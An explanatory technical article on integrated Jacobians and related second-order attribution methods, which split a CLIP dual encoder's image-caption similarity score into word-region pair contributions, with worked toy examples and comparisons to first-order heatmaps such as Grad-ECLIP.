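# Second-order attributions linking caption words to image regions in dual encoders

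## How a dual encoder scores an image against a caption

A dual encoder is a neural network that turns two inputs separately into lists of numbers, then compares the lists. The best-known example is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP takes an image and a caption and returns a similarity score, a single number that is higher when the two match better. Search engines can use these scores to find pictures for a query, and developers build CLIP-style image encoders into larger models that answer questions about pictures.

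Suppose CLIP gives a photograph of a dog leaping after a frisbee on a lawn a score of 0.3 with the caption "a dog jumping for a frisbee" and 0.1 with a caption about a bowl of soup. The ranking is right, but the scores don't show whether the word "frisbee" matched the frisbee in the image. The dog might account for the whole difference. So might the lawn, since people throw frisbees on lawns and photographs of one tend to contain the other.

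Second-order attributions are an attempt to explain the score by splitting it into contributions from pairs of one word and one image region. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) derives the version known as integrated Jacobians. This version depends on the form of CLIP's score and extends integrated gradients, an older technique for models with a single input.

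### Tokens, patches and two vectors

CLIP's text encoder receives the caption as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152 entries. In the versions that researchers explain most often, the image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into a grid of equal square patches and turns each patch into a vector.

Model names include the patch size. ViT-B/32 is a base-sized vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, so it divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid. ViT-B/16 divides the same image into a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens make 5,880 token–patch pairs. The grid also limits how fine an explanation can be. A frisbee 40 pixels across is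 little wider than one ViT-B/32 patch, so a patch-level map cannot trace its outline.

Both encoders are transformers, which pass their vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position can take in information from other positions through an operation called attention. Each encoder must finally produce one vector. The image encoder has an extra position for this, the class token, which is processed alongside the patches and whose final state summarizes the image. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, point out that CLIP's training does not use the final outputs at the patch positions. The patches still affect the score because the class token takes in information from them in the layers, but nothing requires the final vector at the frisbee's position to describe a frisbee.

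A linear projection then carries each summary into a space that the two encoders share, and a last step divides each vector by its own length. Write a for the image, b for the caption, and g and h for the two encoders, with the projection and the division included. The score is the dot product:

s = g(a) · h(b) = Σₖ gₖ(a) hₖ(b)

Since both vectors have length 1, the score equals the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and 1. Real models use vectors with hundreds of dimensions, but with only two, the photograph might be encoded as (0.6, 0.8) and the frisbee caption as (0.8, 0.6), for a score of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A soup caption at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

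The score is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a number from the image by a number from the caption. Each term belongs to one coordinate of the shared space. The value of a coordinate depends on the whole image or the whole caption, so the terms don't correspond to individual patches or words.

The two encoders also work independently. The photograph has the same vector whatever caption it is compared with, so a search engine can compute the vectors for its whole collection once and store them. The word "frisbee" doesn't affect how the image encoder processes the disc, because the caption and image are combined only in the dot product. Text search also encodes its two sentences separately, often with the same network. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) uses the common name for this shared-network arrangement, a Siamese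 network. Integrated Jacobians were first used to explain encoders of this kind.

### What contrastive training rewards

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a transformer to predict the words of each caption from its image, but it learned to recognise objects three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing word prediction with a matching task, in which the model predicts only which text as a whole goes with which image, made training a further four times more efficient.

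It works on batches. Each batch contains N images and their N captions, and the model computes the score of every image with every caption, N × N in all. Training raises the scores of the N true pairs and lowers the rest. For image i, the quantity to maximise is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

where sᵢₖ is the score of image i with caption k. The loss is the average of −log pᵢ over the batch, averaged again with the same quantity for captions choosing among images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences count. Radford's team started it at 0.07, at which a lead of 0.1 in the score makes a caption about four times as probable as its rival. They used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared just over a billion combinations.

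Nothing in this procedure links a word to a region. There are no boxes around objects, and the only feedback is whether the right caption scored highest. Many captions in a batch of that size will mention dogs, so it helps if "frisbee" moves the caption vector closer to photographs with frisbees in them. Linking "frisbee" to the disc would achieve this, but linking it to lawns and leaping dogs would often work too.

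Captions that would separate such possibilities can be very scarce. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 10 million web captions and found 333 that mention both a man and a newspaper, but only 6 that also include "real" or "statue". They found 219 that mention a bear and a river, but only 2 that also include "inside" or "outside". Even where such captions exist, two that differ only in the decisive word will seldom appear in the same batch. CLIP may still learn correct word–region links, since they are useful for the task, but whether it does has to be measured.

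### The left-to-right text encoder

CLIP's text encoder uses a mask that blocks each token from attending to later ones. This affects any word-level explanation, because the vector at a token can hold information only about that token and the ones before it. In the frisbee caption, the vector at "dog" depends only on "a dog", so it would be identical in "a dog sleeping on a sofa". The vector at "frisbee" can hold information about the whole phrase.

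The caption's summary therefore has to come from the end. CLIP appends an end token after the last word, where it has access to the whole caption, and projects that token's final state into the shared space. Radford and colleagues chose the mask to keep open the option of starting from a pre-trained language model or adding next-word prediction as a second task, not to help match images with captions.

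*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) compares CLIP with people who look at a scene while they hear a sentence such as "The boy will eat the cake". The mask keeps information about "cake" out of the vector at "eat", so CLIP needs to encode the full sentence only once. But later words still take in information from earlier ones, so a value attached to "frisbee" deep inside the encoder may partly belong to "jumping for a".

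### The models

A few models recur in this research. The percentages below are the zero-shot accuracies of their large (L) versions on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In a zero-shot test, the model picks the class whose description scores highest with the photograph, without training on the labelled examples.

- OpenAI CLIP is the original family from 2021, trained on a private dataset. It includes ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 (75.5%), as well as older convolutional image encoders.
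- OpenCLIP on LAION: Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used the open-source OpenCLIP code to train the same ViT architectures on public web data, up to about two billion pairs (75.2%).
- OpenCLIP on DataComp uses the dataset DataComp-1B from *DataComp* (2023), about 1.3 billion pairs that passed a strict filter (79.2%).
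- OpenCLIP on DFN uses pairs that another network selected. Such a data filtering network is commonly itself a CLIP model, according to *Data Filtering Networks* (2023) (81.4%).
- SigLIP 2, which Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, built at Google DeepMind, replaces the choice within a batch by a yes-or-no decision on every pair (82.5%).

These figures rate recognition of the whole image. They carry no information about which part of the photograph the answer came from.

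SigLIP 2 is also an exception to the earlier description of text and training. It summarises a caption by a learned weighting of all positions instead of taking the end token, and its training linked phrases to image regions. An automatic detector drew boxes for phrases from the captions, and an additional network attached to the image encoder learned to predict the box from the phrase and the phrase from the box. Google DeepMind did not release that network, but its training signal had already changed the image encoder's weights.

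### Attribution, heatmaps and integrated gradients

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define this number relative to a reference input, which they call a baseline. They argue that blaming a cause implicitly involves a comparison with a case in which the cause is absent. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline. When the features are pixels or patches, one can display the values over the image as a heatmap. People usually interpret regions with high values as important for the output.

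A simple attribution method, gradient × input, multiplies a feature's value by the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. This method can fail to credit a feature that changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

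Their remedy is to collect gradients along the whole way. Integrated gradients draws a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance each feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The attributions then satisfy a property called completeness. They sum to the change in output:

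Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

For example, let g(x) = x², with reference 0 and input 2. The derivative is 2x. The point on the line at α is 2α, so the derivative there is 4α, and its average over α from 0 to 1 is 2. Multiplying this average by the distance, 2 − 0, gives an attribution of 4, which is the whole change in output, g(2) − g(0). Gradient × input would use only the derivative at the end point, 4, and give 8. Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so a computer averages the gradient at a number of points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 evaluations of the network.

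*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to both the size and the sign of an attribution. A value of 0.05 stands for an increase of 0.05 in the output, and a negative value stands for a decrease. But completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, so two complete methods can divide it differently. For example, take the function min(x₁, x₂), with both references at 0 and inputs 1 and 3, so that the output rises by 1. Integrated gradients assigns all of the increase to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from reference to input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the different orders in which the features could switch from reference to input, assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method over the other is somewhat subjective.

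Applying integrated gradients to CLIP means holding the caption fixed and treating the score as a function of the image alone. With a black reference image, the values over all patches of the dog photograph sum to the photograph's score minus the black image's score with the same caption. If the patches on the disc sum to 0.08, that is the disc's contribution to the match with the whole caption, including the words "dog" and "jumping".

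## Why one heatmap per image cannot match words to regions

The heatmap does not show how much of the disc's 0.08 comes from the word "frisbee" and how much from "dog" or "jumping". A more accurate heatmap would not show this either, because each patch's single value is a total over the words, and very different ways of matching words to regions can have the same totals.

### From pairs to totals

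Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, start from the simplest possible similarity model, a linear one, in which every input feature adds a fixed vector to the output in proportion to its size. They use one encoder for both inputs, but the algebra also works for two. Let image feature aᵢ add aᵢuᵢ to the image vector, and let caption feature bⱼ add bⱼvⱼ to the caption vector. Then

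s = (Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ) · (Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)

Each term on the right belongs to a pair of features, one from the image and one from the caption, so no term belongs to a patch alone. CLIP's encoders are far from linear, so obtaining a table of pairs from them takes more work, but CLIP multiplies their outputs in the same way.

Call the table's entry for patch i and token j Aᵢⱼ. A first-order attribution has room for only one value per patch or per token, so a whole row or column of the table has to go into it:

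image heatmap at patch i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

caption heatmap at token j = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

With the caption fixed, integrated gradients give image patch i the value Σₖ cᵢₖ hₖ(b), where cᵢₖ is the patch's contribution to coordinate k of the image vector and h(b) is the caption vector. Because the caption affects this value only through h(b), splitting h(b) into contributions from the tokens also splits the patch's value into one part per token, plus a remainder for the reference caption. The remainder should be small if the reference caption carries no information. The heatmap shows only the sum of these parts, so each token's contribution can't be recovered from it.

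Other first-order methods mask parts of the input and measure how the score changes. Baniecki and colleagues prove that one family of these methods also gives each patch a total, equal to its individual effect plus a fixed fraction of all its interactions, including those with other patches.

With the caption held fixed, integrated gradients fully account for how much each patch adds to the score, but they can't divide that amount among the words. Opitz and colleagues write that first-order methods "do not suffice" for similarity models. Shankar and colleagues call integrated gradients "not applicable" to dual encoders, which goes too far.

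### A dog, a ball and three tables

Take a photograph with two regions, a dog and a ball, and a caption with two words, "dog" and "ball". Suppose the score is 0.24. Here are three ways in which a model could arrive at it:

| Matching | Dog region, "dog" | Dog region, "ball" | Ball region, "dog" | Ball region, "ball" | Image heatmap (dog, ball) | Caption heatmap ("dog", "ball") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
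| Correct | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Swapped | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Undifferentiated | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.12 |

The three models produce identical heatmaps, even though the first links each word to its object, the second links each word to the other object, and the third has learned only that dogs and balls appear together.

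Encoders that behave like this are easy to construct. Suppose we leave out the division by length, and the dog region contributes (0.4, 0) to the image vector while the ball region contributes (0, 0.4). If "dog" contributes (0.3, 0) to the caption vector and "ball" contributes (0, 0.3), the dot products give the correct table. Exchanging the two words' contributions gives the swapped table, and setting both to (0.15, 0.15) gives the undifferentiated one. The caption vector is (0.3, 0.3) in all three cases. Because the models differ only inside the text encoder, an image heatmap that depends on the caption only through this vector must be the same for all three, however good the method.

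A trained CLIP is unlikely to have "dog" and "ball" completely swapped, but some other tables with the same totals are quite plausible. Every table of the form [[0.12 − t, t], [t, 0.12 − t]], with regions as rows and words as columns, has these totals and therefore gives the same heatmap. At t = 0.04, a third of each word's contribution comes from the wrong object. At t = −0.06, the correct pairs contribute 0.18 each and the wrong pairs −0.06 each, so the wrong pairs lower the score.

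The ambiguity grows with the size of the table. The 5,880 pairs of a ViT-B/16 image and a 30-token caption have only 226 totals, and one is redundant because the patch totals and the token totals must have the same sum. That leaves 5,655 values undetermined.

### Heatmaps that change with the caption

One might object that image heatmaps for CLIP already depend on the text. They do, and a current method, Grad-ECLIP, is a good example. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, start from the attention operation in the last layer of the image encoder, where each patch i has a value vector vᵢ, which holds the information it can pass on to the class token. The heatmap at patch i is

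Hᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λᵢ v_ic)

where c runs over the entries, or channels, of the value vector. The weight w_c is the gradient of the score with respect to channel c of the attention output at the class token, so it measures how much that channel matters to the match with this particular caption. The weight λᵢ measures how closely the patch corresponds to what the class token's attention selects for, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao's team use it instead of the model's own attention weights, which are close to zero almost everywhere. ReLU sets negative results to zero. The same calculation at the text encoder's end token, summed over its last eight layers, produces a caption heatmap for a fixed image.

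The caption affects the image heatmap through w_c. In one photograph of a person on skis, the prompt "holding" produces high values around the hands, and "standing" produces them on the legs. But when a caption has several words, the heatmap reflects all of them at once.

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, make this explicit for any first-order method that can run on masked inputs. For Grad-ECLIP, they show that a patch's value equals its value with every word masked, plus one share for each word. They find the shares by masking different sets of words and comparing the resulting heatmaps. This recovers information about word-patch pairs, but it takes many heatmaps and amounts to a second-order attribution.

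### Prompting with a single word

Giving CLIP the word "ball" alone and computing a heatmap for it is a way round the problem that takes less computation. Grad-ECLIP's results offer some support for this. Zhao and colleagues used 60 photographs to compare the heatmap for a two-word phrase, such as "young horse", with the sum of the heatmaps for its two words. When both words fitted the image, the average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjective-noun pairs and 0.981 for verb-noun pairs.

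I would be wary of reading much into these figures.

Adding the two words' values at each patch gave cosine similarities of 0.962 and 0.974 with the phrase's heatmap, and taking the larger value instead gave the same figures. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so these figures describe where the phrase's heatmap is high, not how much each word adds to the phrase's score. The added word's score alone accounted for 61% of the variation in the phrase's score when the word fitted the image, and 11% when it didn't, as with "white" for a picture that contains no white horse.

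"Ball" and "a dog chasing a ball" have different text vectors, so their scores with the photograph differ. A heatmap for "ball" explains only the first score. In the longer caption, the text encoder processes "ball" in the context of the earlier words and represents the whole sentence with a single fixed-length vector.

That sharing can be very uneven. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) encoded captions that list four objects and checked which single-object text had the closest vector. For OpenAI's CLIP, the closest text named the first object in 50% of cases and the fourth in 7%. For captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the figures were closer, at 35% and 22%. A prompt naming only the fourth object could therefore produce a strong match even if that word hardly affected the caption's vector.

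The position of a caption's informative words affects retrieval, even when the words themselves stay the same. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) added one to five copies of "This is a photo." before detailed captions, and retrieval got worse for every model tested, including SigLIP 2.

*Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that adding a plausible but false detail to a short, correct description can raise CLIP's score. To understand why, a developer needs to know what the added phrase contributes within the longer description. Prompting with the phrase alone produces a heatmap for the phrase's own score, not the score of either description.

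A table of pairs makes it unnecessary to change the prompt, because the column for "ball" already gives that word's part in the full caption's score. Moeller and colleagues sum the columns for a phrase to get its heatmap. Shankar's team do the same for successively longer beginnings of a sentence, such as "the boy" and "the boy will eat".

### Reading two heatmaps together

Grad-ECLIP provides one heatmap for the image and another for the caption, but the two don't show which word matches which region. For "a dog is playing with frisbee", the words with the highest values are "dog" and "frisbee", and Zhao's team point out that these correspond to the highlighted regions of the photograph. However, the viewer has to connect the word "frisbee" with the disc by knowing what a frisbee looks like. In the dog-and-ball example, all three models have the same image heatmap and the same caption heatmap,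 so even using both, a viewer cannot distinguish a correct matching from a swapped one.

Combining the maps by arithmetic doesn't help either. Multiplying each region's total by each word's total and dividing by the score gives 0.12 × 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.06 for every pair, which is the undifferentiated table, whichever model produced the maps. Zhao and colleagues leave it to future work to associate each important word with each important region.

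### Where one heatmap is enough

Many questions, such as whether CLIP relied on an object or its background, require patch totals rather than word-region pairs, and Grad-ECLIP is good at finding the patches that matter. Zhao's team deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in the order given by each method's heatmap, 0.5% at a time for 100 steps. CLIP's accuracy, averaged over the steps, was 0.246 with Grad-ECLIP's order and 0.285 with the next best method's. A lower average means that the important pixels were deleted earlier. Grad-ECLIP's heatmap peaked on the labelled object in 89% of cases, compared with 58% for the second-best method on that measure. Grad-ECLIP took about 0.017 seconds per heatmap on a single graphics card, while RISE, which randomly masks the image many times, took more than 6 seconds.

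Caption heatmaps are useful for questions that don't involve image regions. Zhao and colleagues found that, among the 1,000 most frequent words in a set of COCO captions, words that people rate as more concrete had higher average importance. Concreteness accounted for 32% of the variation. This comparison needs only a total for each word.

They also asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without heatmaps and 80.0% with them. The gain is encouraging, but the study used only ten images, and everyone did the round without heatmaps first, so practice may explain part of it.

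The choice of method also matters little when the caption names one object. In "a photo of a dog", most of the match should come from "dog", so the table has one large column and the row totals are close to the values in that column. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli tested this on grids of four pictures, measuring how much of the attribution fell on the correct word-picture pairs. Grad-ECLIP and integrated Jacobians both scored 0.71 on CLIP ViT-B/16 when the caption named one object. When it named four, Grad-ECLIP fell to 0.25, the level of chance.

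## Integrated Jacobians: splitting the score into word–region pairs

A match between a word and a region depends jointly on the caption and the image. Integrated Jacobians therefore first separate the joint part of the score from anything the image or the caption contributes alone. For this, Moeller and colleagues use two reference inputs: a black image, r_a, and a caption, r_b, that consists only of padding tokens, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length.

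### The mixed difference

Write f(a, b) for the score of image a with caption b. The joint part of the score is the mixed difference:

f(a, b) − f(r_a, b) − f(a, r_b) + f(r_a, r_b)

Suppose the four scores for the frisbee photograph are as follows:

| | Frisbee caption | Padding only |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Black image | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Replacing the black image with the photograph raises the score by 0.25 when the text is the frisbee caption, but by only 0.04 when the text is padding. The mixed difference is the gap between these increases, 0.21. Changing the text instead gives the same number, since replacing the padding with the caption adds 0.22 to the photograph's score and 0.01 to the black image's.

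Anything that depends on only one input cancels out. If a photograph scored higher than a black image by the same amount with every caption, that amount would appear in both increases and disappear in the subtraction. A model that rated the image and the caption separately and added the two ratings would always have a mixed difference of zero.

In a dual encoder, the four terms combine into a single dot product:

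(g(a) − g(r_a)) · (h(b) − h(r_b))

So the mixed difference compares two movements in the shared space, from the black image to the photograph and from padding to the caption. It equals the score if all three scores involving a reference are zero. In the example they aren't, and the mixed difference is 0.21 while the score is 0.30.

### The derivation

Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derived the method for pairs of sentences, and Moeller and colleagues extended it to two different encoders. (Lucas Möller is the first author of both papers, but the later one spells his name Moeller.)

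The derivation is easier to follow if each patch and each token is a single number, xᵢ for patch i and yⱼ for token j. Take a toy model with two patches, whose values are 2 and 1, and two tokens, whose values are 1 and 3. All references are zero, there is no division by length, and the encoders are

g(x) = (x₁², x₁x₂)

h(y) = (y₁, y₂)

The image vector is (4, 2) and the caption vector is (1, 3), so the score is 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 10. Both references have the vector (0, 0), so the mixed difference is also 10.

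**Write the difference as an integral.** The change in a function between two points equals its derivative added up along the way. Using this once for the image and once for the caption gives

mixed difference = Σᵢⱼ ∫∫ ∂²f(x, y)/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ dxᵢ dyⱼ

where x runs from r_a to a, and y from r_b to b. The mixed derivative inside the integral measures how much the effect of patch i on the score changes when token j changes slightly. Up to this point, f could be any sufficiently smooth model with two inputs.

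**Insert the dot product.** In a dual encoder, f is the sum of gₖ(x)hₖ(y) over the coordinates k. The image encoder's output doesn't depend on y and the text encoder's output doesn't depend on x, so

∂²f/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ = Σₖ (∂gₖ(x)/∂xᵢ) (∂hₖ(y)/∂yⱼ)

**Separate the integrals.** Each factor contains only one of the two variables. The double integral therefore becomes a product of two single integrals:

mixed difference = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ [∫ ∂gₖ(x)/∂xᵢ dxᵢ] [∫ ∂hₖ(y)/∂yⱼ dyⱼ]

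**Choose straight paths.** As in integrated gradients, the image moves from its reference along the line x(α) = r_a + α(a − r_a), with α going from 0 to 1. Patch i covers the distance (a − r_a)ᵢ at a constant rate, so this distance comes out of the integral and leaves the average derivative along the line:

Jᵃₖᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂gₖ(x(α))/∂xᵢ dα

The encoder's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input, so Möller's team call its average along the path an integrated Jacobian. The caption has its own integrated Jacobian, Jᵇ, averaged along the line between padding and the actual tokens.

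**Collect the terms for each pair.** The entry for patch i and token j is

Aᵢⱼ = (a − r_a)ᵢ (Σₖ Jᵃₖᵢ Jᵇₖⱼ) (b − r_b)ⱼ

In the toy model, the image at α is (2α, α). The derivative of x₁² with respect to x₁ is 4α there, which averages 2. The derivatives of x₁x₂ are α with respect to x₁ and 2α with respect to x₂, which average 0.5 and 1. Multiplying by the distances, 2 and 1, shows that patch 1 contributes (4, 1) to the image vector and patch 2 contributes (0, 1). The tokens contribute (1, 0) and (0, 3). The dot products of these contributions fill in the attribution table:

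| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Patch 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

When the integrals are exact, the entries sum exactly to the mixed difference. For a real network, approximating the integrals by averaging over N points introduces a small error. Treating the sum as the score is a further approximation that relies on the references scoring close to zero.

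The choice of a straight path affects the individual entries but not their sum. Suppose patch 1 of the toy image changed from 0 to 2 before patch 2 changed from 0 to 1. The product x₁x₂ would stay at zero until patch 2 changed, so patch 2 would receive all the credit for it. The table would contain 4 for patch 1 with token 1, 6 for patch 2 with token 2, and zeros elsewhere. The total would still be 10, but patch 1 would no longer be linked to token 2.

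The same product shows a limit of the table. The term x₁x₂ requires both patches, so it is an interaction within the image. The straight path splits it equally between two rows, so someone who saw only the table would think each patch matched token 2 on its own.

### Why the encoders must be independent

Some vision-language models let words and patches attend to one another inside the network. The image encoder's output is then g(x, y), the text encoder's output is h(x, y), and the mixed derivative of each product gₖhₖ has four terms:

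(∂gₖ/∂xᵢ)(∂hₖ/∂yⱼ) + (∂gₖ/∂yⱼ)(∂hₖ/∂xᵢ) + hₖ ∂²gₖ/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ + gₖ ∂²hₖ/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ

Every term can depend on both variables, so the double integral no longer separates into two single integrals. A computer could still estimate it, but with 50 points on each path, it would need second derivatives for 2,500 combinations of a partial image and a partial caption. Independent encoders require only first derivatives, for 50 partial images and 50 partial captions.

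Apart from independence, the method requires only that the encoders are differentiable. Moeller's team applied it to unmodified CLIP models with both convolutional and vision transformer image encoders. Baniecki and colleagues applied it to SigLIP 2, which differs from CLIP in its training loss and in how it summarises a caption.

### From a photograph and a caption to a table

In a real model such as CLIP ViT-B/16, each patch is a vector of 768 numbers and each token is a vector of 512. With 196 patches and 30 tokens, a table that pairs each number in the patches with each number in the tokens would have about 2.3 billion entries. Attributions are additive, so summing the entries that belong to the same patch and token leaves one entry per patch–token pair.

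Moeller and colleagues use PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. The computation goes like this:

1. Choose a layer in each encoder and attach a hook to it. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever data pass through the layer, so nobody has to rewrite the model's own code. Moeller's team usually choose the second-last hidden representation.
2. Run the photograph and the black image up to the image encoder's hook, and the caption and the padding up to the text encoder's hook. Save the vectors at every position.
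3. Place N points on the straight line between the reference's vectors and the actual ones. The usual N is 50.
4. Pass each point through the remaining layers. Then backpropagate from every coordinate of the final vector to the hook, which gives the derivatives at that point.
5. Average the derivatives over the N points to obtain the two integrated Jacobians.
6. Multiply each averaged derivative by the distance that its number moved between reference and input, and sum the results within each patch and each token.
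7. Multiply the two resulting matrices. With a patch grid of height H and width W and a caption of S tokens, the result is a table of size H × W × S.

Multiplying the matrices before summing gives the same table, but summing first avoids the 2.3 billion entries.

Step 4 takes most of the computation. Opitz and colleagues put it at 2 × D backward passes, where D is the number of coordinates in the shared space. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 coordinates, so it needs 1,024 passes, each covering all N points. The points don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many of them in parallel. Hooking a later layer also saves time, because each backward pass ends at the hook. Memory can run short for long inputs, because each Jacobian has an entry for every pair of output coordinate and input value.

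Once the table has been computed, one can use it to answer many questions without running the model again. Summing a phrase's columns gives its heatmap, and summing the rows for the patches inside a box drawn around the disc gives one value for each token. The developers describe selections in both directions on the PyPI page for the code package, *exCLIP*.

The same procedure works for two captions or two images, with the same encoder on both sides. Two captions produce a table of S₁ × S₂ entries. In an example from Möller and colleagues, a text encoder scored two sentences at 0.82, and the table matches "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and "coffee" with "coffee". Two ViT-B/16 images produce 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. A viewer can select a box in one image and see a heatmap over the other. Each entry still pairs one feature from each input, so these tables don't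 show interactions between two patches of the same photograph either.

### One vector per patch, one vector per token

After step 6, each patch has a list of numbers, cᵢ, with its contribution to every coordinate of the image vector. Each token has a similar list, tⱼ, for the caption vector. An entry of the table is their dot product:

Aᵢⱼ = cᵢ · tⱼ

The vector cᵢ depends only on the photograph and the black image, and tⱼ depends only on the caption and the padding. The disc therefore has the same vector whether the caption is about a frisbee or a bowl of soup, and all differences between the two tables come from the token vectors. A high value for the disc and "frisbee" means that the disc moved the image vector in roughly the direction that "frisbee" moved the caption vector, not that CLIP used the word to search the photograph. If the two movements point in opposing directions, the entry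 is negative and the pair lowers the score.

A dot product also depends on the lengths of the two vectors. A patch that moves the image vector a long way can have large values in many columns, so it's worth comparing the disc's value for "frisbee" with its values for the other words before concluding that the match is specific. If two tokens, such as "frisbee" and "lawn", moved the caption vector in the same direction, their heatmaps would differ only in strength, even though the words mean different things.

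To explain its results with this form, a search engine could compute the patch vectors of each photograph once and store them, as it does with image vectors. Explaining a new query would then require only the query's token vectors and a matrix multiplication. However, the engine would need to store 196 vectors per photograph instead of one.

### How the table relates to ordinary heatmaps

With the caption held fixed, integrated gradients assign patch i the value cᵢ · h(b), assuming the same layer and the same black image. The token vectors sum to the caption's whole movement, h(b) − h(r_b). Summing row i over all tokens therefore gives

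Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ = cᵢ · h(b) − cᵢ · h(r_b)

This is the caption's integrated-gradients heatmap minus the padding's. Similarly, summing a column over all patches gives the token's value with the photograph minus its value with the black image.

In the earlier example, the disc contributed 0.08 to the match with the frisbee caption. If it contributes 0.01 to the match with padding, its rows in the table sum to 0.07. They might contain 0.05 for "frisbee", 0.03 for "jumping", −0.01 for "dog", and zero for the remaining words.

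The equation is also a simple way to test an implementation. The difference between the two heatmaps should equal the table's row sums, apart from the error of averaging over N points on the text side.

### Other methods that combine two encoders

Although the result is second-order, every ingredient is a first-order attribution. Integrated gradients explain each coordinate of the image vector and each coordinate of the caption vector, and the table combines the results:

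A = Σₖ IG(gₖ, a) ⊗ IG(hₖ, b)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every value for a patch by every value for a token. Replacing integrated gradients with another first-order method gives a different second-order method.

BiLRP, which Eberle and colleagues introduced in 2020 for pairs of images, uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output value back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions, and a parameter, γ, gives extra weight to positive connections. Eberle's team derived rules for passing relevance back between pairs of neurons, which would require a huge table at every layer. They then proved that running LRP separately for each output coordinate and multiplying the results at the end is equivalent.

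BiLRP needs no path of intermediate points, and its entries sum to the similarity score in networks with ReLU units and no bias terms. However, it needs a suitable rule for each type of layer. Sammani, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2022), in *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, object that new architectures, including transformers, require new rules. Integrated Jacobians avoid this problem because they need only derivatives, which PyTorch computes automatically for any of these layers. Eberle's team foresaw that other first-order methods could replace LRP in their formula, though the result could no longer be interpreted as a Taylor expansion of the score.

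#### Using a single step

The cheapest variant takes gradient × input for each coordinate. Moeller and colleagues derive it from their own method by setting both references to zero and N to 1, so that the only point on each path is the input itself:

Aᵢⱼ = aᵢ (Σₖ ∂gₖ/∂aᵢ ∂hₖ/∂bⱼ) bⱼ

They describe this as equivalent to Interaction-CAM, the method of Sammani and colleagues, but the original produces one heatmap for each of two images rather than a table of pairs. Each heatmap is a weighted sum of the encoder's channels. A channel's weight depends on how strongly both images activate it and on how well the score's gradients agree between the images, and a ReLU removes negative weights. Both methods use activations and gradients from both inputs at a single point. In the comparisons by Moeller's team, "Interaction-CAM" is best understood as the one-step table.

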